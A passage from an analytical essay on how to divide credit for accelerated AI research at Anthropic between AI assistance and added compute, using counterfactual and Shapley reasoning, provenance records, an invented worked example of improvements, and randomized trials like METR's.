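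One can also reply without disputing the numbers. By Tadepalli's own account, Anthropic expanded R&D compute because AI had made researchers more productive. Without AI, the company would have had no reason to expand compute, so the whole doubling would disappear. If only the additional compute were removed, the pace would fall from 2 to 1.46, a loss of 54% of the increase. These counterfactual values, 100% for AI and 54% for compute, add up to 154%. Shapley values, which assume that compute could have grown without AI, give almost exactly the earlier split of 55% and 45%.

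Both answers are correct, but they suit different decisions. The compute that AI made worthwhile should count as part of AI's effect when the question is whether AI set off the acceleration. For slowing the acceleration down, it is more useful to count compute separately, because governments can restrict it. Tadepalli thinks his result favours such restrictions. Anthropic's threshold seems closer to the second approach, since it contrasts automated research with added computing power.

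Data on R&D compute over time would show whether the expansion happened. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures the public should be able to follow. If R&D compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's explanation would fail. Even if it did grow faster, Anthropic would still have to explain how it divides the credit.

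### Where records of origin can help

A record of origins can help a laboratory choose which improvements to test for what would have happened without AI, though the record alone can't answer that question. A laboratory may merge thousands of changes in a year and can't investigate them all. With a usable record, it could pick out the improvements in which AI systems played a substantial part and test the most important.

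It could begin with ablations on small models, which measure the value of each improvement, whoever had the idea. The laboratory could then ask experts how long the team would have needed without AI, ideally showing them the dated notes but not the names of the contributors. Multiplying the gain by the delay, as a fraction of the year, gives a rough value for AI's part:

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency | Originated by | Delay without AI | AI's value over the year |
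|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cap on updates | 2% | AI system | 6 weeks | 0.2% |
| Better scheduling of jobs | 8% | AI system | 1 week | 0.2% |
| New filter for training data | 5% | Researcher | 20 weeks | 1.9% |

In this invented example, AI systems came up with two of the three improvements, including the one with the largest gain. Yet most of the value they added came from helping to test the filter, a researcher's idea that would have taken another twenty weeks to test without agents. A record of who came up with each idea would leave out this contribution, so the record also needs to include work such as testing. The calculation treats the improvements as independent, and the delays it uses are opinions. But other experts can dispute opinions about particular pieces of work more easily than a single figure for the whole company.

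Directly comparing work done with and without AI relies less on opinion. METR's trial of early-2025 tools randomly assigned whether developers were allowed to use AI on each task, so the difference in time measured AI's effect. A laboratory could do the same with some of its routine research tasks. Provenance records would help it choose tasks that resemble its real work and check that nobody used AI on tasks where it wasn't allowed. Such a trial would probably miss the effect of an idea that changes the direction of a six-month project, because few laboratories would run the same project twice.

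Anthropic may already have some of the necessary records, since METR saw progress attributed to specific staff. Adding AI systems to those attributions would give evaluators a list of improvements to test. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. These evaluators could run ablations on the listed improvements without publishing how they work.
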